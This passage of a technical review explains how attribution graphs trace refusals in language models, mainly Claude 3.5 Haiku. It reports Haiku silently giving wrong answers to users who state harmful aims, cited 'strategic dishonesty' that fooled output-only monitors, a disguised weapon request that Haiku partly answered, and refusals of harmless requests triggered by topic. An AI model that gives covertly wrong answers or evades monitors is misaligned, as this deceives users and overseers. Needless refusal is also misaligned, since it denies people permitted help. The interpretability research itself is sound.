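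A model can also object because a feature stayed off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress a group of "can't answer" features. When a prompt mentions an invented person, Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses that group. A graph of the reply shows the "can't answer" features but not the inactive features that would have suppressed them. A model might likewise refuse a chemistry teacher's request because its unusual phrasing didn't activate the model's features for a legitimate purpose. The graph would show a "harmful request" feature but not that the phrasing led to the refusal.

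The researchers found the features for familiar people by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about Michael Batkin and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when a researcher already suspects what the difference might be. When nobody does, Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that would switch on if a single other feature were removed, but they had not yet tried it. Graphs also leave out how the model's attention patterns are formed, so they miss any part of an objection that depends on this.

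Feature splitting, in which a CLT learns several narrow features where a person would expect one general one, makes it hard to compare two prompts. For example, the twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" shared no feature. The features became narrower as the CLT grew. If a researcher rewords a request and a different "harmful request" feature becomes active, the model may have changed its reason for refusing, or the CLT may have split one reason between two features. A smaller CLT would split features less, but it would also capture less of the model.

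Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. Bleach and ammonia are probably the best-known dangerous mixture of household products, so a CLT could well have a separate feature for them and a general "toxic mixture" feature that stays off for this pair. The graph would then run from the two names through that separate feature, making it look as if the model had memorised the pair, even if the model treats it like any other dangerous mixture.

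*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) measured how much of a model's behaviour a small set of CLT features can reproduce. In one task, the model had to identify the indirect object of a sentence, for example by completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The study kept only the highest-scoring features on each prompt and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name survived. With 50 features, about 27% survived in Llama-3.2 1B and 29% in Gemma-2 2B. With 200, the figures were 43% and 55%, and they varied widely between prompts.

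Chen and colleagues then promoted features just below the cut-off that had a larger effect together with the selected features than their separate effects would suggest. This raised the shares at 50 features to 30% and 34%. The gain is modest, but it shows that ranking features one by one discards some that contribute jointly. The shares also suggest that a diagram small enough to read accounts for only part of a model's behaviour, even on a simple task.

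### Shortcuts that the model does not take

A CLT can also reproduce the right outputs through the wrong intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that CLT training encourages this. The sparsity loss depends on the combined size of a feature's decoder weights. A feature that writes with equal strength to four layers has a combined size √4, or 2, times that of a feature that writes to one layer, while four separate features would incur about four times the penalty of one. The loss therefore favors an early feature that writes the finished result directly into later layers over later features that rebuild the steps in between.

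A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reproduce a model's outputs without following the same steps. The researchers showed this with a small network that they built by hand, so they knew how it worked. The network has four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Its first layer determines whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A trained CLT reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Per-layer transcoders, whose features can write only to the output of their own layer, kept the two steps.

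The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout. The researchers also traced how Gemma-2 2B continues a standard software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were also active on different kinds of text, and steering them changed the output. The CLT graph had no such features and made the prediction look memorised.

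Nobody knows how Gemma produces the word, so the CLT may be right here and the per-layer transcoders may have added a step that the model does not need. Ameisen and colleagues also report shorter average paths for CLTs (2.3) than for per-layer transcoders (3.7), and argue that this is an advantage because shorter chains are less likely to break at a missing feature. For many purposes, a shortcut does no harm if it predicts the model's behaviour correctly, but the question about an objection is whether the intermediate step exists.

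Repetition in the training data can produce a different kind of false feature. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a function that returns the absolute value of each of its inputs. When he made one combination of inputs occur 5% of the time, the transcoder learned a feature for that combination, although the function treats every input separately. This happened only when the repetition and the pressure for sparsity were both strong enough, because using one feature for the whole combination incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using several for its parts. Often-repeated warnings about bleach and ammonia might have the same effect on a CLT.

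Olah notes that transcoders have limited room to diverge from the model, since each one has to match the model's real activity after a single step. He also tried a remedy, penalising differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and of the function it approximates, meaning the rates at which their outputs change with their inputs. This removed the false feature in his example but slightly distorted some of the others. He describes the note as very preliminary.

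Both errors make a model seem to rely on wording more than it does. If a CLT graph of the cleaning refusal runs straight from the product names to the refusal, the model may still have worked out the danger in between. Finding a "toxic mixture" step in the graph is stronger evidence than not finding one, provided that the label is right and that suppressing the step in the original model stops the refusal. If the step is missing, a researcher can build a second graph with per-layer transcoders to see whether it appears there.

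### From one refusal to refusals in general

Explaining why a model refuses a whole class of requests requires generalising from single graphs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied how stable such generalisations are for an older family of methods, which score the connections between a model's components over a set of prompts and keep the most important ones as a circuit. They repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, paraphrased the prompts, and varied the settings, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. Small changes produced very different circuits. The fast approximations these methods use caused some of this instability, but the effect of a single connection also varied greatly between prompts when the researchers computed it exactly.

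An attribution graph does not average over prompts, so it avoids some of this instability. But the variation between prompts suggests that a graph of one refusal is weak evidence about another, even if the two requests differ only in wording. Supporting a general claim about refusals requires graphs for many paraphrases.

Global weights are an attempt to get around this. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the decoder weights of one feature by the encoder weights of another to obtain a connection strength that is the same for every prompt. In principle, this could reveal everything that tends to activate a "harmful request" feature. In practice, all the features share the same residual stream, so many pairs have a large weight even though they are never active together. The researchers correct for this with data on which features occur together:

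corrected weight = *V* · mean(*a*(*s*) · *a*(*t*)) / mean(*a*(*t*))

Here *V* is the raw weight from source *s* to target *t*, and the means are taken over a large set of texts. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, point out that the corrected weights often differ greatly from the raw ones, so the result depends on which texts are used. If the texts include many warnings about bleach and few about other hazards, bleach will look like a major cause of refusals.

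The correction also hides cases where one feature suppresses another. Suppose a feature for a legitimate purpose always switches off the "harmful request" feature. The two are then never active together, so the product *a*(*s*) · *a*(*t*) is always zero, and so is the corrected weight. The list would omit one of the most important influences on whether the model refuses.

### Labels and how researchers score them

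Every conclusion about substance also depends on the feature labels. Ameisen and colleagues say that theirs are typically much too coarse to match what a feature responds to. A feature labelled "harmful request" might respond only to requests about household chemicals, or only to requests phrased as commands. In the second case, the feature would be detecting a surface cue, but the label would make it look like a judgement about harm.

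Chen and colleagues use three scores that can expose such labels. Clarity measures whether another model, given only the label, can write texts that activate the feature. Purity measures whether the label separates texts that activate the feature strongly from those that activate it weakly. Responsiveness measures whether natural texts that fit the label reliably activate the feature. A feature that responds only to bleach and ammonia would score badly on responsiveness if its label were "toxic mixture", since passages about other toxic mixtures would not activate it.

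Golimblevskaia and colleagues add a check for whether a feature responds to surface cues. They use the feature's weights to predict which words should activate it, then run each word through the model on its own. If the word alone activates the feature, they label the feature with that word. If not, the feature depends on context, and they trace which earlier words contributed to its activation.

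Good scores also have limits. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. They also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Labelling and grouping the features of one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so several groups have tried to automate it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example texts and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sort the descriptions into supernodes, at a cost of about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They used two tests to compare the results with human annotations of 15 Gemma-2 2B graphs. In the first,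 a language model read a supernode's description and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for the human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size, compared with 10% for guessing. In the second, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate a feature in the group, and the scores were almost equal, at 81.8% and 81.7%.

The first test favours the automatic method because it scores groups by how similar their descriptions are, and the method builds its groups from those descriptions. The second test is more informative because it uses the features' real activity. Its results suggest that the automatic groups are about as coherent as the human ones, but they don't show that either kind corresponds to a step in the model's computation. The researchers tested that correspondence on 100 prompts like the one about Dallas.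 The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them, and suppressing the group lowered the probability of the right answer. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to reveal the structure that earlier work had found.

The instructions to GPT-5 mini would cause a problem with objections. They tell it to leave out groups that concern the prompt's format, grammar or punctuation, on the grounds that these describe the prompt's surface form and not the reasoning. That is sensible for questions about capitals, but the surface form may be the cause of a refusal. In the constructed example, this rule would remove the dialogue-format feature, which has an influence of 0.36. Anyone using the method to look for surface cues would have to rewrite that instruction first.

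Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label features by how they behave on new prompts. A language model writes four or five sentences similar to the original but with different content, and fixed rules sort each feature by where it is active. On the Dallas prompt, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is". On the new sentences it was also active on "as" and "the", always just before the word "capital", so they labelled it as promoting "capital". The same approach could help with a refusal if the new prompts included other dangerous mixtures and harmless uses of the same products. Birardi and Paulo suggest such near-miss prompts as a next step, but they have tested the method only on two-step factual questions so far.

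They scored their groups of features by trying to use them to change Gemma-2 2B's answers. To change Indianapolis into Saint Paul, for example, they suppressed the groups for Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota and its capital. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random features from the same layers.

| Subject of the questions | Swaps | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
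|---|---|---|---|
| US states and their capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Book characters and authors | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products and company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings and painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled groups clearly did better than chance, though Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and they adjusted the strength when the first attempt failed. They tested the random features the same way. On the 49 swaps that allowed a comparison with human groups, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human groups 38 times.

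In three of the four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, although they rarely produced the intended new one. This matters for experiments on refusals, which usually suppress a feature and check whether the refusal disappears. Random features might make it disappear too, so these experiments need a matched control. The evidence is more convincing still if a researcher can replace one reason with another and the model's objection changes to match.

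## Two refusals traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced two refusals by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. One user asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Another asks how to make a weapon but disguises the request, and the model begins to answer before it refuses. Both attribution graphs contain a step between the alarming words and the refusal. The researchers intervened on that step in the original model, but it is harder to determine what the step represents.

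### The cleaning advertisement

The graph explains only the refusal's first token, "I", which the researchers treat as a good proxy for the decision to refuse. It does not cover anything the model determines later, such as which reason to give the user.

The input features respond to the words "cleaning", "bleach" and "ammonia" and to the format of a human-assistant dialogue. The word features activate a group that the researchers labelled as the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia, which also covers related household products such as vinegar. This group activates another for harmful requests from a human, which leads to features for an assistant refusing. Those lead to features that promote "I" at the start of a refusal. The boundaries between the groups are fuzzy.

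A side branch contains features that represent an assistant warning a user. The danger group activates them, but the assistant features and the refusal features both inhibit them. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training pushed the model so hard towards its standard apology that the model gives it instead of a warning, even where a warning would be suitable.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model, setting them to −2 or −3 times their usual activation, and recorded the model's most likely reply.

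| Suppressed features | Reply |
|---|---|
| none | refuses |
| dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | writes the advertisement, and adds a warning later |
| harmful request | does not refuse at once, and writes something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement |
| human and assistant dialogue | warns the user immediately instead of giving the usual refusal |

Suppressing the danger features reduced the four groups that depend on them to between 0% and 55% of their usual activation. The model still wrote a warning later in the advertisement because the researchers had suppressed the danger features only on the user's words. Those features could activate when the model itself wrote "bleach" and "ammonia".

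Without the "harmful request" features, the model wrote a safety notice instead of the advertisement. This is the best evidence that the refusal depends on more than a link between the two names and refusing. If safety training had taught the model only that link, it should have written the advertisement once the refusal was gone. The features that come before the "harmful request" features therefore carry information about the hazard, which the model can also use in a reply that isn't a refusal.

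The dialogue result supports the same reading. Here the refusal did depend on a surface cue, the dialogue format, whereas in the constructed example the model still refused without the format feature. But without the dialogue features, Haiku still objected by warning the user. The objection seems to have come from the danger features, and the format seems to have determined whether it was a refusal or a warning.

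These results come from one reply per intervention, and the interventions went well beyond switching features off. The published test also has no control with random features, so random damage might have ended this refusal. But random damage is much less likely to have produced an advertisement in one test and a safety notice about the right hazard in another.

### What the single-product control excludes

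Haiku will advertise either product alone, so neither name triggers the refusal by itself, nor does a request to advertise a cleaning product. As the two constructed models illustrated, this control can't distinguish a refusal based on the toxic gas from one based on the pair of names. The graph adds the danger group as evidence, but a feature for the pair of names could easily have received the same label.

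How much this matters depends on what we expect of the model. Most people who know not to mix bleach with ammonia learned it as a fact and could not derive it from the chemistry, yet nobody would conclude that their objection is only about words. A model may likewise have stored the link between the pair and the toxic gas, and a refusal that uses this link rests on substance. The refusal would be a mere association if the model had linked the pair directly to declining, without the gas as an intermediate step. The safety notice and the warning are evidence against that.

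A model can still misapply a fact it has stored. The prompt asks about cleaning "with bleach and ammonia" and doesn't say that anyone will mix them. A shop might advertise bleach for the bathroom and ammonia for the windows in the same leaflet. A model that responded to the situation would write the leaflet, perhaps with a line warning customers not to mix the two. If Haiku refused this request too, the names alone would be enough to trigger the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues don't report testing such a request.

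They also report no graph for bleach and vinegar, which produce chlorine gas when mixed. The danger group covers vinegar too, so a graph could show whether the same step leads to a refusal for this pair. It should if the group represents dangerous mixtures in general.

### The general "harmful request" feature

The researchers used corrected global weights, which apply across prompts, to find out what usually activates "harmful request" features. They traced one general "harmful request" feature back to features for particular harms, such as assassination, blackmail and criminals, which are active on many kinds of text and not only in dialogues with an assistant. They also traced it forwards to refusal features in deeper layers.

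Corrected global weights depend on the texts used to correct them, so Lindsey and colleagues checked the result with attribution graphs. They built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these features were also strongly connected to one another in the global weights. This agreement makes it less likely that the weights are an artifact of the chosen texts. It is weaker evidence about the model itself, because both calculations use the same cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and would share its errors.

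All 200 prompts were harmful. A feature that is influential in most of them helps produce refusals, but it could be detecting either harm or wording that harmful requests share. Harmless requests with the same vocabulary would help tell the two apart, but the published check doesn't include any.

The influential features also clustered weakly into several groups with different meanings. The researchers conclude that refusing is more complicated than a single yes-or-no test for harm. They suggest it may work like a funnel, in which many detectors of specific harms feed a few general notions of harm, which then trigger one or more standard refusals. They leave open how narrow the funnel is.

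If every refusal passes through one general feature, that feature contains no information about why the model refused, and a researcher has to look further back for the reason. If refusals about weapons and political controversies take separate routes, the route itself indicates the kind of reason. Several features may also be able to trigger a refusal independently, a redundancy that researchers have studied with other feature methods.

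### Harm concepts from pretraining

Two kinds of features lead to refusals. Some respond to a particular dangerous concept, such as a backdoor in the context of hacking, and are active mostly on ordinary text like that used in pretraining. Others respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically in a dialogue where a human has just made one. The concept features activate the request features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned many separate categories of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning combined them into general "harmful request" features, which trigger refusals.

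They also found very few refusal features in feature sets trained only on pretraining text. This fits the hypothesis but supports it only weakly, because a feature set can capture only features that are active on its training text. Pretraining text contains few refusals by an AI assistant, so these sets would contain few refusal features no matter when the model acquired them.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is a more direct test. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares open models this way and finds that a localised part of the change in their weights accounts for refusal but not for general abilities. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier findings that safety fine-tuning adds a transformation specific to unsafe requests. Both suggest that fine-tuning adds a fairly distinct mechanism for refusing, but neither shows that this mechanism takes its input from concepts the model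 had already learned.

Models that refuse a harmful request in English often comply with the same request in a language with less training data. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced this gap in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for Indian languages, and found that the model still detected harm in those languages. In the middle of the network, the direction that represents harm was nearly the same in English and in the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. We would expect this if a model learns about harm from text in many languages but learns to refuse mainly from examples in English, though other explanations may also fit.

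Sarvam-30B represented the harm in both languages, but the language of the prompt, a surface property, affected whether it refused. A graph therefore has to show not only a harm feature but also its link to the refusal, as the graph of the cleaning refusal does.

If the wiring hypothesis is right about Haiku, it strengthens the case that the cleaning refusal is based on the actual danger. The model would have learned about toxic fumes from ordinary text before it was trained to refuse, so its danger features would not be a by-product of safety training. But a feature for assassination is likely to be active on a history of the First World War as well as on a request for help with a murder. Unless the model also works out what the user wants, wiring such features to refusals will make it refuse harmless requests because of their topic.

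Goel and colleagues built exploratory attribution graphs for 20 replies, chosen because they gave too little attention to a person's disclosure of suicidal thoughts. In Gemma-2 2B, features for distress fed into a hub of features for hedging and negation. In Llama-3.2 1B, suicide-related cues led through features for depression to forum-style formatting and an apology. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, features for suicide risk activated features for crisis resources, but a separate supportive-letter pattern shaped the reply.

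All three models represented the topic, and what they wrote next depended on other features. This evidence is only suggestive because the graphs cover 20 selected replies from small models. Goel and colleagues say they have not established that models mistake such disclosures for harmful requests.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the "refusal direction" in earlier work may represent harm in general rather than the act of refusing. When Goel and colleagues removed this direction from Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused far less, but it also became less likely to mention the risk of suicide or self-harm. On a set of Reddit posts weighted towards those it had refused, the share of replies that mentioned the risk fell from 73.7% to 52.6%. This is roughly what we would expect if the direction represents some recognition of danger as well as the tendency to refuse.

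### A weapons request that the model recognised late

When a user directly asks Haiku how to make a certain weapon, the graph of the refusal is similar in structure to the one in the cleaning case. The weapon's name activates features for that kind of weapon. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making the weapon, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The features for dangerous-weapon requests, together with features for dialogue and for requests in general, activate the "harmful request" and refusal features, which promote "I".

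In the disguised version, the user hid the weapon's name so that the model had to work it out. Haiku wrote the name, gave part of an answer and then refused. According to the graph, several processes each contributed part of the name to the output, and the model never combined the parts internally. It had no representation of the weapon that could have led to an objection until it had written the name.

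Once the name was in the text, features for the weapon were active, but features for making it were not. Two features that may be related to refusals were active at only about 30% and 10% of their highest levels on the plain request. The graphs trace the next few words mainly to copying, grammar and the user's request for instructions, with no strong path towards refusing. They don't show why those two features stayed so weak, because attribution graphs leave out inactive features.

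Lindsey and colleagues think the model had not connected the name in its own reply with the user's request for instructions. It made the connection only when its reply restated what the user wanted. At that point, features for making the weapon were about 80% as active as on the plain request, and "harmful request" features were also active. The model still had only about a 5% chance of refusing immediately, and it refused somewhat later.

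To test this explanation, the researchers went back to the point where the model had just written the name and set a feature for making the weapon to ten times the level it would reach later in the reply. The "harmful request" features rose to 70% of their level on the plain request, and the probability of the reply continuing with "I", the usual start of a refusal, reached 85%.

They then tried features that respond to the weapon's name in more general contexts. Refusal did not become the most likely outcome at any strength they tested, including 50 times. Its probability rose from almost nothing to 6% at most, although the model sometimes refused earlier in its reply than before.

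The graph was less successful at explaining why the model eventually stopped complying. It showed one group of features promoting the refusal, so the researchers switched that group off. With attention patterns frozen, as they are in the graph, the model still refused, in different words. When attention was free to respond to the change, the model kept complying. The second test is more realistic, and it indicates that these features work mainly by redirecting attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

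### Naming a weapon and asking to make one

The gap between 85% and 6% is good evidence that the model was not refusing because of the simplest surface cue, an alarming word. The text named the weapon, and the researchers amplified the features that respond to the name many times over, but a refusal remained unlikely. A feature that combines the weapon with making it did trigger a refusal. That feature is closer to the facts that would justify an objection, since a museum label can name a weapon without anybody wanting to build one.

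The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the name features are in early layers and the strengths of the two interventions aren't comparable, although trying many strengths reduces this concern. The researchers also chose the feature for making the weapon because their graphs had already linked such features to refusals, so a rise in the "harmful request" features was expected. The change in the model's reply is more informative, but it occurred only when the researchers let the attention patterns change, so part of the route from this feature to the refusal is also missing from the graph.

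The result still fits another kind of learned association, in which the feature responds to a phrase. The feature became active during the reply, on the model's own words, which were the start of an answer rather than a request. The user wanted the same thing throughout, but a familiar phrase had appeared in the text by the time the "harmful request" features became active. The phrase may have let the model understand the request, much as a person can miss the point of a riddle until they say the answer aloud. It may also be a cue that fine-tuning has linked to refusing, in which case the model never assessed what the user wanted. Activating the feature would produce a refusal either way, so the interventions don't show which explanation is correct.

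A harmless question that contains the phrase would be a better test. For example, a history student might ask how many years it took a government to make its first weapon of this kind. If the features for making the weapon activated the "harmful request" features as strongly on that question as on the plain request, the phrase alone would be enough to trigger them. If the weapon-making features were active but the "harmful request" features were not, the model would be taking the purpose of the question into account.

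Other results show that incidental wording mattered. When the researchers replaced one word of the disguise with another, which changed neither the request nor the facts that would justify refusing it, the model refused with high probability at a point where its chance of refusing had been about 5%.

In a follow-up published in April 2025, Anthropic examined a similar request whose disguise did not work. The model appeared to refuse it more than it refused the plain question. The unusual format itself may have triggered the extra refusals. But disguising a request for a weapon also gives the model more reason for suspicion than asking plainly does, so the extra refusals could be a response to the attempt to hide the request. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing a harmless request in the same format.

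The follow-up also found related cases in which a feature's example texts were misleading because the researchers had drawn them from too narrow a range. The label "making the weapon" also depends on example texts. If those texts contain only requests for instructions, nobody can tell from them whether the feature would also be active on a history book.

### Refusal graphs of other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than two years old, and a search up to early December 2026 found no published attribution graph of a refusal by a newer Claude model. One obstacle is the amount of data. Anthropic explained in June 2026 that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or the particular words a model uses to express a decision. Its researchers must identify the important features before they can build attribution graphs to study a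 behaviour more fully.

Another obstacle is that when a model reasons in writing before it answers, the first token of the answer may come too late to explain the refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models. Fixing a particular piece of written reasoning made it much easier to predict whether a model would refuse, which shows that the reasoning influences the outcome. In distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger one, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could completely determine whether the model refused.

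A graph for such a model would have to start from a token somewhere in the reasoning, and researchers would first have to find the right one. Lindsey and colleagues name this as a weakness of their method. They also had not extended the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens.

Researchers have better access to open models. Google DeepMind (2025) lists refusal mechanisms among the behaviours researchers can study with its tools for the chat versions of Gemma 3. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) includes a demonstration of safety-relevant features in the largest of these, Gemma 3 27B. In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) built graphs of refusals in the 1B version and argue that a feature's activation strength often reflects a prompt's topic or wording rather than the cause of the refusal.

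Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu built a different kind of refusal graph for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with whole model components as nodes instead of features. They selected the 3,000 connections that contributed most to the refusal direction, out of about 261,000 possible ones, and tested them on 64 harmful prompts.

| Condition | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|
| unchanged model | 93.8% |
| refusal direction removed | 6.3% |
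| refusal direction removed, but the 3,000 connections keep their normal values | 95.3% |
| only the 3,000 connections ablated | 20.3% |

In the Qwen study, ablating three random graphs of matching size as a control left the model's lean towards refusing almost unchanged. The published test of Haiku's cleaning refusal has no such control and covers only one prompt. The nodes in the Qwen graph, though, have no human-readable labels such as "toxic gas" or "making a weapon". The graph shows which connections the refusals depend on, but a researcher would still have to find out what those connections carry to know whether they respond to the danger or to the wording.

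## Wrong answers for users who state a harmful purpose

A model can also withhold help by giving a wrong answer instead of refusing. In November 2025, four researchers at Anthropic, Purvi Goel, Wes Gurnee, Rowan Wang and Joshua Batson, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They paired each of 129 two-option multiple-choice questions with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly without the statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with them.

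Haiku had answered every question correctly beforehand, so the statement changed the other 67 answers. Some similar datasets are less clean. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used a language model to check similar answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The checker disagreed with the official answer on 13% of the samples labelled as honest and 34% of those labelled as lies, so some of the supposed lies were probably correct answers to mislabelled questions.

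Haiku's score of 48.1% is close to the 50% that guessing would give. A model that always chose the wrong option would score 0%. Either Haiku withheld the correct answer on some questions and gave it on others, or something made its choice between the options nearly random.

A wrong answer is harder for users to notice than a refusal. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly incorrect. These responses fooled every monitor in the study that reads only a model's output, but simple probes of the model's internal activity detected them. The behaviour also conflicts with Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. According to the passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may decline without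 giving its reasons, but it should be a "transparent conscientious objector" and make clear that it isn't helping.

Newer models also give wrong answers to users who state a harmful purpose. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests whether monitors can detect when Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, has changed its answer to a biology or chemistry question because of a dangerous context. But only the Haiku study traces the cause to particular features.

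### What an ordinary graph leaves out

The Haiku study needed a different method because the mechanism works through attention. Each attention layer has many heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, and a softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The head then copies information from each position in proportion to its share. An attribution graph freezes the shares at their recorded values, so it covers the copying but not the scores that determined the shares.

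Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem by asking Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. Haiku answered B, and the graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question and to a feature that is active on the tokens following it. So the graph shows that the model wrote "B" because it had copied information from option B, but not how it picked that option over the other two. The researchers say that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". They later found three features that seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these were crucial.

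A graph of one of Haiku's wrong answers would have the same gap. It would show information flowing from the wrong option to the output. But if the harmful statement worked by drawing attention away from the right option, the features that detect harm might have no path to the output, and pruning would then remove them. The usual interventions also keep attention frozen, so they wouldn't reveal the role of these features either.

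### How QK attribution works

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a way to explain the scores. A head computes a query from the position that is attending and a key from the position it might attend to. Each is the residual stream at that position multiplied by a matrix, *Q* or *K*. The score is the dot product of the two:

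score = (*Q* *x*(q)) · (*K* *x*(k)) = *x*(q)ᵀ *W* *x*(k), where *W* = *Q*ᵀ*K*

Here *x*(q) and *x*(k) are the residual streams at the attending position and the other position. Sparse autoencoders can rewrite each of these as a sum of active features, plus a constant (the bias) and an error:

*x* = Σ *a*ᵢ *d*ᵢ + bias + error

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i* and *d*ᵢ is its direction. Substituting these sums into the score and multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

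score = Σ *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ (*d*ᵢᵀ *W* *d*ⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

In each pair, feature *i* is on the query side and feature *j* on the key side. A positive term raises the score, so the head attends more to that position, and a negative term lowers it. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 terms for one pair of positions. Researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

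They also have to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of each edge in a graph passes through each head. For an edge from feature *s* to feature *t* in the next layer, the share carried by head *h*, its head loading, is

loading = *a*(s) · *a*(t) · (*d*(t)ᵀ *O* *V* *d*(s)) · *p*

where *V* and *O* are the matrices with which the head reads information from one position and writes it to another, and *p* is the share of attention that *t*'s position gives to *s*'s position.

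This calculation is impractical with a cross-layer transcoder because edges can span many layers, and the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that an edge can pass through only one layer of attention. However, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an attribution may hold only for the exact prompt.

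Kamath and colleagues used this method to explain the answer about World War II. A fairly small set of attention heads carried the information from option B. On the key side, "correct answer" features on that option raised these heads' scores by interacting with the query-side bias, which is the same for every prompt, and with features for needing to answer a multiple-choice question. These heads therefore always attend more to correct answers, and the effect is stronger when the model has to choose an option. The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could only partly explain how the model works out that 1945 is correct, because error nodes hide some of the inputs.

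QK attribution explains a head's scores, but the head's attention to a position also depends on the scores of the other positions. Attention can shift to option A because A's score rose or because B's fell. The method produces the negative terms, but nobody has automated the search for the ones that matter, so a researcher has to find them by hand. Part of each score also comes from the error terms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers another way to break down scores that also measures how much of a score it leaves unexplained.

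### Three hypotheses about the wrong answers

If the harmful statement had confused Haiku about the facts, the "correct answer" feature should have been more active over the wrong option. The researchers at Anthropic added up the feature's activation over each option. The totals for the right option were lower with the statement than without it, but they were still higher than those for the wrong option in all but 7% of cases, or about nine questions. Even if Haiku got all nine wrong, the right option would still have had the higher total in at least 58 of its 67 errors. So Haiku usually still represented the right answer as correct while giving the wrong one.

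This doesn't show that Haiku worked out the answer and then hid it. When Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they found no clear sign that it first recalled the colour of bananas and then compared it with the question. Instead, certain attention heads checked whether "banana" and "yellow" fit together, which activated "correct answer" features. In the multiple-choice questions, the feature may likewise indicate only that an option fits the question.

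The heads often attended more to the wrong option than to the right one, so they were already passing the wrong answer forward. The right answer often reached the position where Haiku wrote its reply only weakly or not at all. These results count against another explanation the researchers considered, in which the heads attend mainly to the right option as usual and a later step, such as the final MLP, switches the answer.

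This matters for whether Haiku was lying. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false. They contrast this with a conditioned reflex, where a model has learned to produce the output without any sense that it is false. Haiku's case seems to fall between the two. The model marked the right answer as correct, but the mechanism the researchers found has no step in which the model retrieves that answer and decides to give the wrong one.

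The evidence supported their remaining hypothesis, that refusal features keep the heads from attending to the right option. The interactions that normally draw the heads to the correct answer were still present with the harmful statement, but harm-detection features on the key side interacted negatively with refusal features on the query side. The two options ended up with similar scores, and the wrong one was often slightly ahead, which explains why Haiku's accuracy was near 50%.

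### The "refuse and redirect" feature

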